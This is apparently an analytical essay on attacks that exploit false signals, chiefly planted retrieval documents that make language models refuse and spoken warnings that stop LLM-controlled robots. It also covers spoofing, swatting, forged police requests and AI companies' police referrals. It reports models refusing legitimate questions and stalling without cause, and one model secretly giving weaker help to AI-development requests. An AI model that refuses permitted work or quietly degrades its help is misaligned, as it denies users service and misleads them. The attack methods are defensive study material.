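The attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. Documents that Li and colleagues had tested only on Llama 3 blocked 83% of Natural Questions on GPT-5.2, and between 58% and 85% on the other seven models. Testing on a more powerful model didn't make the documents work better on other models. Documents tested on GPT-5.2 blocked 91% of questions on GPT-5.2 itself, but only 53% to 68% on the others.

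Li and colleagues attribute the attack's success across models to similarities in safety training. Different companies teach their models to refuse much the same things, including help with physical harm, prejudice against social groups, and breaches of legal or privacy rules. A document that makes a question appear to break a privacy rule can therefore work on many models, even though their developers trained them separately. Switching to another supplier's model when the first one refuses may not help.

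Shared refusal criteria may not be the whole explanation. The study counted an attack as successful if the model refused on safety grounds or just said it couldn't answer. Some models may have treated the false document as true, or been unable to reconcile it with the others, and so declined for reasons unrelated to safety. If so, an operator who relaxed the model's safety rules would solve only part of the problem.

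### How realistic the attack is

Li and colleagues built their test systems from public datasets and didn't plant anything in a live service. In practice, the attack depends heavily on who can add documents. If only a company's lawyers can edit its document collection, an outsider has to find another way to plant text. A collection of forum posts or customer reviews is much more open. Wikipedia is in between, since anyone can edit it but volunteers may remove an invented court order before a search system copies the page.

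The attacker also has to predict what people will ask. That makes it hard to shut down a general-purpose assistant, but someone who wants to harm a particular business may care about only a few questions, such as whether its product is safe for children. Covering fifty versions of those questions at nine cents each would cost $4.50.

Getting the search system to fetch the planted document is harder than getting the model to refuse. In tests with GPT-5.2, the search system fetched the document for 71% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set. When it did, the model refused 93% to 97% of the time. The attack worked more often as the number of documents given to the model rose from one to ten, presumably because the planted document was more likely to be among them.

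### Defences, in the order an operator should add them

Li and colleagues tested six defences on GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of questions that the attack still blocked, so lower is better.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rephrase the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Look for planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
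| Check that documents fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Ask for a second opinion on each refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Check whether documents are plausible | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Look for fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

None of them works well on all three question sets, so screening can't be the only defence.

An operator should start by separating the user's request from the fetched text, so the system can check the question before adding any documents. If the model would answer the question alone but refuses once it has the documents, the cause is probably in the documents. This adds a short model call for each question. The operator still has to check the final answer, because a harmless question can lead to a page of dangerous instructions.

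Li and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Labelling fetched text as untrusted may help a model ignore planted instructions, but TabooRAG's documents contain none. For agents, Tom's blog suggests fetching pages in a separate process. If a page causes a refusal there, the main session loses that page but can continue its other work.

Next, the operator can screen documents, ideally before they enter the collection. Screening for a known string takes little effort and can work well, as Tom's second encounter suggests. False but plausible documents are much harder to catch. The fake-news detector was the most effective filter on Natural Questions, where it cut the attack's success by 23 percentage points, but it made almost no difference on MS MARCO. Filters also remove good documents, which leaves the model with less to weigh against the planted one. Li and colleagues give this as a reason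 why some filters made the attack slightly more successful.

If a document gets past the filters and causes a refusal, the system can drop it and try again. The second-opinion defence, which asks the model to reconsider, barely helped because the planted document also supplied a convincing reason to refuse. The system can find the document by leaving out one at a time. If one of five documents is responsible, this takes three tries on average and five at most. If two are responsible, leaving out one won't help, but the system can try to answer from each document separately. That fails when the answer requires facts from several documents.

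If 5% of questions end in a refusal and each of those needs five retries, the total number of model calls rises by 25%. An attacker could push up the bill by causing many more refusals, so the operator should limit retries and temporarily set aside any document that keeps causing refusals. If the model refuses the question even without any documents, the refusal should stand. Otherwise someone with a dangerous request would get several extra chances at an answer.

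A document that causes refusals may be genuine, such as a real court order or product recall. If the system leaves out a source to avoid a refusal, the answer should tell the user which one, because the user could otherwise miss a real warning.

When retries fail, the system should return a visible error. Anthropic's 2025 documentation lists three ways its models could refuse: a special stop code, an error from a check on the input, or an ordinary written reply. Software that looks for only one will miss the others. A malware scanner should report "not checked" and hold the file, and an agent should say which step it couldn't complete.

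Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 initially gave less effective help with requests aimed at developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. After complaints, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). It said flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model and developers would receive a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also covers the change. A detailed reason can help someone probing for weaknesses, so an operator may prefer to show the user a general category and keep the details in its logs. But hiding the refusal altogether makes faults like Tom's harder to find and does little to stop TabooRAG, which needs no feedback from the target.

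The operator should then clear the planted text from the saved history. They have to block its source first, or the next fetch will bring the text back. Removing only the affected part keeps the rest of the user's work, whereas deleting the whole conversation is simpler and safer if nobody knows where the text is. In a group chat, though, deleting the whole conversation would let one member destroy the others' history by posting a single message. Copies may also remain in summaries or in an agent's long-term notes.

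Some cases should go to a person, especially when a delay could do serious harm, such as when someone is defending a hospital's network during an attack. This defence takes the most staff time, and an attacker can overload it. If one planted document blocks 300 questions in a day and staff spend four minutes on each, they need 20 hours. Grouping the refusals by the document they share reduces them to one case, and removing that document may fix all 300. Frichette recommends an alert when refusals suddenly increase, which would also have given Tom's operator somewhere to start investigating.

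## Designing lockouts, tripwires and emergency stops that outsiders cannot easily set off

When a planted document makes an AI model refuse a question, the system can drop the document and try again. Lockouts, tripwires and emergency stops allow less time to reconsider. A tripwire raises an alarm when someone touches something nobody has a reason to touch, such as a decoy file, and an emergency stop halts a machine. These mechanisms act at once because an intruder or a robot arm can do serious damage in seconds, and they often act on a signal whose sender nobody has verified.

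In some cases a computer could verify the signal in milliseconds, and a designer who leaves out the check has made a clear mistake. In others nobody can verify the signal in time, so the designer has to ensure that a wrong response does little harm.

### Blocking by network address

Computers send data across the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and recipient. Like the return address on an envelope, the sender's address isn't needed for delivery, so an attacker can put in somebody else's and frame an innocent machine. Engineers call this spoofing. The trade magazine Network Computing once described a hypothetical attack using forged packets from every AOL address, when AOL was a large American internet provider. A firewall that blocked the apparent sender of each packet would have shut out AOL's customers.

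Connections that begin with a handshake are much harder to forge. Under TCP, the protocol behind most email and much web traffic, the client sends an opening packet. The server sends a hard-to-guess number to the address on that packet, and the client must acknowledge the number before any data flows. A forger normally doesn't see the reply, because it goes to the real owner of the address. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* therefore advises against blocking an address over traffic outside an established connection. It also recommends blocking only a single packet or connection where possible, and keeping any block on an address brief, because providers often reassign addresses to other customers.

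*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) describes an October 2024 attack on Tor, a network of volunteers' computers, called relays, that hides where its users are connecting from. Someone sent forged connection requests that made the relays appear to be scanning other networks for open services. This set off automated abuse complaints to the relays' hosting companies, and a few relays went offline. The complaints began on 20 October, and volunteers and outside researchers took until 7 November to trace the source and get it shut down. Tor's users noticed nothing, but some relay operators still had to persuade their hosts to reinstate their accounts after the attack ended.

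A scan detector is a kind of tripwire. It raises few accidental alarms, because few people have an honest reason to try a login service on a stranger's machine, but anybody can forge the source address on the first packet of a scan. A post on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, describes a company that sent a complaint to the owner of every address from which such a packet seemed to come. The company did not try to filter out forged packets, although most of the packets were apparently forged.

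A detector could answer the opening packet and raise an alert only if the other side completes the handshake. It would miss many real scans, because scanners often don't complete it. But a scan does little harm by itself, so missing some is acceptable if it avoids accusing the wrong people.

Internet providers can stop spoofing at the source by dropping outgoing packets whose sender addresses don't belong to their customers. Providers can take years to do this, so anyone who builds a blocker has to assume that some sender addresses are false. CAIDA, a research group, tests networks for spoofing. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Jul 2025* (2025) lists a network called ACS-Internet that was first found letting forged packets out in September 2016 and was still doing so. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists the network as apparently fixed on 12 March, nine and a half years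 after the first detection.

An attacker can exploit decoy files in a similar way without forging packets. A hostile colleague can send someone a link to the decoy under an innocent name, and the log will accurately show that the victim opened it. Ending that one session and asking the person what happened would do less harm than disabling the account.

### Censorship equipment that cuts off third parties

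National censorship systems can be turned against third parties when they act on requests without verifying who sent them. These systems watch traffic crossing a country's border for forbidden words, websites or protocols. Some also keep blocking traffic between the same two machines for a minute or more after a forbidden request, even if the later traffic is harmless. *Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) showed that an outsider can trigger this lingering block by sending a server a forbidden request across the border with the victim's address as the sender. The censor then cuts the victim off from that server.

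The handshake failed to prevent this because every censor the researchers tested accepted an incomplete one. The attacker therefore didn't need to see the server's reply. The researchers attacked only machines they controlled, sending forged packets from Seattle that appeared to come from test machines around the world.

| Country | How long a block lasts | Packets needed to maintain it | Success in the tests |
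|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 seconds to 3 minutes | 4 every three minutes | 0% to 100%, depending on location and protocol |
| Kazakhstan | 2 minutes | 1,093 a second | 100% with encrypted web requests, half the locations with unencrypted ones |
| Iran | 3 minutes | About 728 a second | 100% |

The attack needs so few packets in China because some Chinese equipment blocks everything a client sends to one service on a server. The Iranian and Kazakh systems block only a single connection route, identified partly by a port number that the victim's computer picks. The attacker can't predict that number, so they have to cover all 65,535 possibilities. Even so, the attack using Iran's system took only 422 kilobits a second, which an ordinary home connection can supply.

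In Iran and Kazakhstan, every matching packet also restarts the block's timer, so a blocked computer that automatically retries prolongs its own block. Bock and colleagues advise victims to stop sending for a few minutes or connect through a proxy, whose address the attacker may not know. A designer can avoid the problem by letting a block expire on schedule unless there is new, verified evidence.

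For the attack to work, the attacker generally has to be on the same side of the border as the victim, on a network that lets forged packets out. The forged traffic also has to pass through the same censorship equipment as the victim's, which probably explains many of the failures in China. The attacker gets no confirmation that the block worked.

Censors could close the gap by requiring a complete handshake, but outgoing and incoming traffic may take different routes, so a single device may receive only one side of the connection. Bock and colleagues suggest dropping only packets whose sequence numbers fit the offending connection, or removing the lingering block. Requiring a complete handshake is easier for an office firewall, because all of the office's traffic usually passes through one place.

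Operators can sometimes add a check on evidence quickly. In 2014 China's censors were automatically blocking addresses copied from the public server list of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship. VPN Gate's developers added innocent addresses to the list, and China blocked those too. After two days the censors started checking whether an address belonged to a VPN server before blocking it.

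China's response to a newer weakness was less complete. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders could also trigger blocks on QUIC, a protocol that many websites now use instead of TCP. They reported the attack to China's computer emergency team. By 13 March 2025 China had stopped blocking QUIC traffic in both directions, but the attack still worked from inside the country.

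### A certificate revoked with a forged key

Some signals carry proof that a computer can check, and the only danger is that it checks the wrong part. A website's certificate lets browsers confirm that they have reached the real site. The certificate contains a public key, and the site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. If the private key leaks, an impostor can pose as the site, so industry rules require the company that issued the certificate to revoke it within 24 hours.

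*How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (Böck, 2017) describes a test of whether certificate issuers verify reports of leaked keys. Hanno Böck, a journalist and security researcher, registered two domains without revealing his name and got free test certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo, the two largest issuers. He then made a fake private key for each, posted the fakes on a public website and reported them along with genuine leaked keys he had found. Comodo noticed that something was wrong with the fake, but Symantec revoked the certificate.

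The certificates used RSA, in which the public key includes a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. A private key file usually contains *p* and *q* and repeats *N*. Böck's fake combined the certificate's *N* with private numbers from an unrelated key. In an example with small numbers, the certificate's *N* might be 3,233, which is 61 × 53. The fake file would also give *N* as 3,233 but list the primes as 47 and 71.

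The two values of *N* match, but *N* is public, so anyone could have copied it. Multiplying the primes gives 3,337 instead of *N*, which shows that the key is fake. In a real key the primes are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work them out from *N* with an ordinary computer. The issuer can also sign a random message with the reported key and verify the signature with the certificate's public key. Either check takes a fraction of a second, so the 24-hour deadline was no reason to skip it.

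Others may have made the same mistake as Symantec. Nearly all the instructions Böck found for matching a key to a certificate recommended the inadequate comparison, including a page on Comodo's site. A function in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had the same flaw, which its documentation listed under "bugs".

A reader's comment under Böck's post suggests a better design, in which the person reporting a leak signs the revocation request with the leaked key. The signature proves that the reporter holds the key, so software can process the request in minutes. Böck replied that the issuer Let's Encrypt already allowed this. Owners who have lost their key still need another route, but a person can handle those cases.

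Symantec also handled recovery poorly. Even after Böck had told the company under his own name that the key was faulty, its support staff told him, in his role as the anonymous domain owner, that the key had been compromised. They didn't say where it had appeared, so a real owner would have had no specific evidence to dispute. In a reply quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Symantec said it had immediately corrected its key check and was reviewing how it communicated with certificate owners.

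### Framing the owner of a tracking tag

A genuine signal can also mislead if an attacker records it and plays it back elsewhere. Tile sells small Bluetooth tags for keys and bags. Each tag broadcasts an identifier. Nearby phones with the Tile app report it and their own location to the company, which shows the owner where the tag is. Stalkers can hide one in someone's bag, so the app offers a scan that looks for unfamiliar tags while the user walks around for about ten minutes.

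Kumar, Raymaker and Specter analysed Tile's Android app and worked out how an attacker could frame an honest owner (*Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol*, 2025). The attacker records the identifiers of the owner's tag from nearby and rebroadcasts them near somebody else. If that person runs a scan, the app shows an unknown tag that seems to be following them, though the real tag may be across town. The identifier points to the owner's account, and Tile has said it will help police identify the owner of a suspicious tag if a court orders it.

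Tags change their identifiers every 15 minutes, but the same 8,640 identifiers repeat every 90 days. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by recording a tag for 90 days. They don't report testing the framing attack, and they couldn't inspect Tile's servers, where the company might have other evidence, such as reports from the owner's phone that the tag was at home.

They suggest that Tile check whether a tag could have produced the identifier at the time of the scan. This would reject old recordings, although the computation would be slow. It wouldn't catch an accomplice who stands near the owner and relays each identifier over the internet within its 15-minute lifetime. Only evidence that the tag itself was present, such as finding it in the bag, would settle the question, so a scan result alone should lead to a search rather than an accusation.

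Apple, Google and Samsung avoid this problem because they don't claim that a detected signal proves who is responsible. Tile does claim this, to discourage abuse of a mode that hides tags from scans so that thieves can't find them. Users of that mode have to show identification and agree to a $1 million fine if a court convicts them of stalking with a tag. But the scan leaves out tags in that mode, so it can most easily be used to frame owners who haven't turned the mode on.

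### Robots that halt when they hear a warning

A spoken warning carries no authentication, and a robot can't safely wait for any before responding. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested what happens when someone plays a false warning near a household robot controlled by a language model. The attacker needs only a hidden $5 speaker and a phrase of up to about five words.

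The robot was simulated. At each decision, the model received an artificial picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the microphone picked up. It chose one of 25 actions, including stopping. Steinberg and Gal tried 15 phrases on four models, with seven sets of instructions and three ways of passing speech to the model. They counted an attack as successful if the model stopped the robot.

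| Model | Everyone's speech in one transcript | Transcript with speakers labelled | Owner types, microphone picks up others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

Every model made the fewest false stops when the owner had a separate typed channel. The reason is unclear, because the paper describes the false warning as arriving through the microphone in one passage and in the typed message in another. Labelling a voice as unknown clearly helped only InternVL. The percentages are low because they average over weak phrases and every set of instructions. Direct orders to stop generally worked much better than descriptions of a hazard. False warnings of an overheating motor, which a camera can't see, stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4%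 for warnings of a spill on the floor.

Two different warnings usually worked better than one warning repeated. With the six most effective phrases, the success rates were:

| Model | One warning | Same warning twice | Two different warnings | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 69.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3% | 35.8% | 65.8% | 79.2% |
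| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, two different phrases are two to four times as effective as a repeated one. These figures support at most twice, and almost no difference for Gemini. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Different phrases may instead work better because they give the attacker more chances to hit an effective one. Pairing an order with a hazard worked slightly better than pairing two orders (31.3% to 28.0%), which is weak evidence against this second explanation.

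Models stopped completely less often when told to be more careful. But they often stalled in other ways, by repeatedly acknowledging the warning or calling a person for no reason. The next table shows the four models' average results for the five most effective phrases.

| Instruction to the model | Full stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (no defence) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
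| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and ask the operator | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all audio warnings | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Require three warnings in five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The instruction about registered voices did little because the model receives only text and can't recognise a voice. Although requiring three warnings looks best, an attacker with a speaker can easily play three, and a person whose sleeve is caught may shout only once. The averages also hide large differences between models. When told to ignore audio, Gemini was disrupted in 5% of trials and Qwen in 98%, but Qwen often stalled without an attack, so the false warnings accounted for only 31.5 percentage points.

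Steinberg and Gal report that every defence that reduced attacks also made the models respond less to real hazards. They give percentages only for the instruction to ignore audio, under which the response to real hazards fell below 7% on all four models, and to 0.6% on GPT-5-Nano. They don't report how much the other five instructions reduced it. Some reduction is hard to avoid, because a false warning and a true one can contain the same words, and instructions about words can't separate them.

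Removing a model's safety training does not solve the problem either. A version of Qwen without it stopped about as often (14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% with it) and was much less reliable when nobody was attacking it. The study did not test physical robots or defences outside the model. Steinberg and Gal recommend such defences, including voice recognition before the transcript reaches the model. That would block a stranger's voice played through a hidden loudspeaker, but the robot would also ignore a visiting child who shouts at it to stop.

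### Letting several sensors vote

Industrial plants have long used several sensors to reduce both false stops and missed dangers. Suppose each sensor has a 10% chance of a false trip in a year and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and that the sensors fail independently.

Suppose two sensors fail independently, and each has a 10% chance of triggering a false stop and a 1% chance of missing a danger. If either sensor can stop the machine, the chance of a false stop is 19% (1 − 0.9²) and the chance of missing a danger is 0.01% (0.01²). If both sensors have to agree, the chance of a false stop falls to 1% (0.1²), but the chance of missing a danger rises to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²) because a single sensor's failure is enough to miss it.

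With three sensors and a majority vote, an error needs two or three sensors to be wrong together:

False stops: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Missed dangers: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

| Arrangement | False stop in a year | Missed danger | False stop in a year if an attacker holds one sensor at "danger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |
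| Both of two | 1% | 1.99% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree works better than a single sensor on both counts, but it needs two more sensors. The calculation assumes that a sensor that trips falsely stays tripped until an annual inspection. If staff reset it within a day, two false trips will rarely overlap, so arrangements that require sensors to agree do even better.

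The last column shows how voting limits an attacker who controls one sensor. If two of three sensors must agree, the attacker can cause a false stop only when one of the other two trips by mistake. The attacker can also silence the sensor. This disables the stop completely if the system has two sensors and both must agree, but a two-of-three system still works as long as both remaining sensors detect the danger.

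All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently. If they always failed together, three would be no better than one. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses, or 0.1% of all dangers, have a shared cause, such as dust that covers all three sensors at once. A two-of-three vote then misses about 0.12% of dangers in total, four times the figure in the table.

Requiring several sensors to agree gives no protection against an attacker who controls a channel they all share. Three microphones in one room will all pick up the same speaker, so the chance of a false stop is close to 100% however the votes are counted. A robot that receives two different warnings through one microphone has the same problem, because anyone who can play sound into that microphone can fake both. So does a hosting company that receives complaints from fifty networks about one Tor relay, because a single forger could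 have caused them all. Before counting votes, a designer should ask what one person would have to control to produce them all.

Sensors that measure different things are harder to fool at the same time. For the overheating motor, adding a temperature sensor inside the motor gives far better evidence than adding a second microphone. But if both sensors' readings pass through the same computer, someone who breaks into it can fake them both.

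### When to accept false stops

Voting reduces false stops but does not eliminate them, and the right arrangement depends on how much a false stop costs. In an invented example using the sensors above, a real danger arises once in ten years and missing it costs $10 million, while a false stop costs $20,000 because the line takes a day to restart. Ignoring the price of the sensors, the expected yearly cost is $3,900 if either of two sensors can stop the machine and $858 if two of three must agree.

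If better procedures cut the restart to half an hour and the cost of a false stop to $1,000, an either-of-two arrangement costs $290 a year and a two-of-three arrangement costs $326. The more sensitive either-of-two arrangement is now cheaper because it misses fewer dangers and its false stops no longer cost much. A faster restart also limits the damage from deliberate misuse. Someone who causes a false stop every month does $12,000 of damage a year instead of $240,000.

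When a missed danger can kill, the stop should be easy to trigger, and the designer should make the restart quick and safe. Anyone standing near a robot arm should be able to stop it with a button that cuts power to the motors without going through a language model. A shouted warning can pause the arm while the system reads the motor's temperature and checks for people nearby. If a household robot's only task is to fetch a bottle, a pause of a few seconds does almost no harm.

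Restarting needs stronger checks than stopping, because a forged "all clear" could injure someone. Releasing the stop button shouldn't restart the machine. A trained person should inspect the machine and then give a separate restart command. To keep restarts quick, the display should show which sensor tripped and what it measured, and every shift should include someone authorised to restart the machine. If the same microphone causes repeated stops, staff can take it out of use while the button and the other sensors keep working.

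Stopping must also be safe. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of a bath could cause the injury it was supposed to prevent. It should finish lowering the person to a seat and then stop.

The case for requiring proof is stronger when a mistake is hard to undo or when the proof is easy to check. Remotely wiping a phone can destroy data for good, so a stranger's report should never be enough to trigger it. Revoking a certificate can take a website offline, but the issuer can check the key in less than a second, so it can protect visitors from an impostor without trusting every report of a leak.

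## Deciding when a system may alert the police

An operator can unlock an account it has locked, but it can't call back the police after alerting them. Officers decide what happens next, including whether to search a house or draw their weapons. Emergency dispatchers have dealt with faked alerts for years, so their experience is a good starting point for anyone who wants software to alert the police.

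### Swatting

Swatting, the hoax that YouTube suspected in the Brady case, is named after SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police send to shootings and hostage-takings. The caller typically claims to have killed one person and to be holding others, because that story brings the strongest response.

A dispatcher who hears a caller confess to a shooting can't wait for proof. Some callers really have shot someone, and a wounded person may have only minutes. Even if nine in ten such calls were hoaxes, ignoring them all would leave a household without help in the tenth.

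In December 2017 Tyler Barriss, in Los Angeles, falsely told the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding other relatives at gunpoint. Another man had recruited him after a quarrel over a video game with $1.50 at stake. The intended victim had given a former address, where Andrew Finch, 28, now lived. Finch had no part in the quarrel. When he came to the front door, an officer across the street shot him dead within seconds. A court sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison, and in 2023 Wichita agreed to pay Finch's family $5 million.

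Alan Filion, a teenager in California, turned swatting into a business. According to the US Justice Department, he made more than 375 hoax calls and threats between August 2022 and January 2024. His targets included schools, places of worship and government officials. He received a four-year sentence in 2025. In 2023, Motherboard had reported on an account that charged $50 for a raid on a home and $75 for closing a school, and journalists later linked that account to him. Responding to such a call costs far more than those prices, even if nobody gets hurt.

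Some police forces keep a registry of people who expect to be swatted. Seattle's police started one in 2018. A resident attaches a note to their address, and the dispatcher passes it to the officers. They still go, but they know that the call may be a hoax. A warning does little if it doesn't reach the officers in time. The security journalist Brian Krebs had told his local police that someone might swat him, but about six months later, in 2013, officers surrounded his house and handcuffed him.

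Nobody appears to have measured how many injuries registries prevent. Registries don't protect people like Finch, who had no reason to sign up. And because a violent person could also register, police can't treat a registry note as a reason to stay away.

Calling back has similar limits. The hoaxer may answer if the dispatcher rings the number that called, so ringing a number already on file for the address is a better test. A hostage might sound calm under threat, so a calm answer doesn't prove that all is well, but it gives officers a reason to keep their distance and ask the resident to come outside. The route of the call is another clue. Barriss went through Wichita's city hall because a distant caller can't just dial another city's emergency number. Dispatchers can tell officers how a call arrived while they are driving to the address, so the check doesn't delay them.

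### Criminals posing as police

In a forged emergency data request, the attacker instead poses as a police officer. American companies normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant before they give police a user's data. In an emergency, they may hand it over at once, without a judge, if they believe in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious injury.

Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given users' addresses, phone numbers and network addresses to criminals who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts. Apple supplied data for 93% of the emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta for 77% in the first half of 2021. The bystander is the user, who probably never learns of the request. Criminals can then use the address for harassment, including swatting.

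A message from a genuine police address shows only that the sender controls the mailbox. The company should therefore phone the agency on a number it found independently and ask for a supervisor who knows about the case. Online portals that register officers in advance also help. Krebs reported in 2024 that Kodex, which runs such a portal, had handled 1,597 emergency requests in a year, and that 485 of them (about 30%) had failed a second round of checks. Some of those senders may have been real officers who filled in the form badly.

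OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* directs government agencies to Kodex and lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. That is about one a week, so OpenAI's staff have time to phone about each request. A company that receives thousands has to plan for the calls, but it can also check before it discloses anything. A call takes minutes, and the company can't take back an address once it has disclosed it.

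### Scanning for images of child abuse

Many online services scan uploads for images of child sexual abuse. US law requires a provider that finds apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

Scanners use two methods. One computes a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little or not at all when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. This method can find only images that have already been catalogued. The other method uses a classifier, a model that predicts whether an image looks like abuse. It can find new images, but it has to infer what the picture means.

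In February 2021, Google's classifier wrongly flagged photographs that two fathers had taken for medical reasons, the *New York Times* reported in 2022. One father, in San Francisco, had photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. The other, in Houston, had taken similar pictures for a paediatrician. Their phones had copied the images to Google's servers. Google reported both men and closed their accounts.

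Police cleared them both. In San Francisco, the investigator first obtained a warrant for everything in the father's Google account, including his searches and location history. The investigator then couldn't reach the father because his email address and phone number both depended on Google. Google refused to restore either account even after police found no crime.

Google said its staff had reviewed the images, so human review isn't enough if the reviewer sees only what the classifier saw. The message from the nurse would have explained the pictures. These were accidents, but they show what an attacker could achieve with a picture that looks criminal out of context.

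### Apple's plan to resist planted images

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner for photos on their way from its phones to its cloud storage. Critics objected that somebody could frame a user by sending them doctored pictures. Apple's design tried to prevent this in three stages:

1. The phone compared each photo with a list of known abuse images, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Apple could learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30.
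2. Above that threshold, Apple's servers computed a second, different hash, which attackers couldn't examine, and discarded pictures that failed to match again.
3. A person then looked at low-resolution copies before Apple closed the account and reported it.

Apple aimed to flag fewer than one innocent account in a trillion per year, and assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. A user with a million photos would then have one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is less than 1 in 10³².

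That calculation covers only accidental matches. Soon after the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from an iPhone operating system and published it. Within hours, other people had made a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash, from a photo of a dog and a patch of grey noise. In later collisions, both pictures looked like ordinary photographs. Someone who can make one such picture can make 30, so an attacker can reach the threshold with some effort, without relying on chance.

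The collisions alone weren't enough to frame an iPhone user. The attacker would also have needed the hashes of real abuse images, which Apple encrypted on the phone. The doctored pictures would then have had to match on the second hash and get past the reviewer, who would be unlikely to report a picture of a dog. An ambiguous picture might have got further, given how Google's reviewers judged the fathers' photos. Apple also said the published version wasn't the final one.

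None of the three stages helps if the planted image is genuine abuse material, because every match is then correct. The only useful evidence is who sent the file, whether an app saved it automatically and whether the owner ever opened it. If the operator includes this information in its report, investigators have a chance to notice that the owner may have been framed.

Apple delayed the scanner within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody ever tested these defences on real users.

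### When AI companies report their users

Chatbot conversations are harder to judge than images, because most people who write about violence are telling a story, asking about the news or venting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews them. Software flags an account or a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. Serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria and sometimes advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

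OpenAI has loosened its rule for alerting the police. In 2025, it wrote that it might refer cases in which reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported. It now says a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support.

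One of them concerned a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, they couldn't tell whether he had raised a subject himself or was answering a question.

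Anthropic reported at least one user that autumn. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the company's software flagged the chats of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to shoot up a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats and judged the threat credible, and the company told the local police. She now faces a felony charge. The sheriff says she admitted using Claude like a "diary", which confirms that she wrote the messages but not that she meant them.

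The number of referrals is a poor measure of their quality. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts, and ten of the users are planning an attack. Reviewers refer nine of those ten, and wrongly refer 1% of the rest. Police receive nine correct reports and about 100 wrong ones. A company with these results could truthfully say that its referrals had disrupted violent plots. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. The most useful figure in it would be the share of referrals that police found to be groundless.

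### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The pressure to report more comes largely from one case in which OpenAI stayed silent. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in 2025, and staff had reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, told the Canadian government that OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but had not told the police because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under the looser criteria. The ban ended the company's view of that account, but the killer kept using ChatGPT through a second one, which OpenAI discovered after her name became public.

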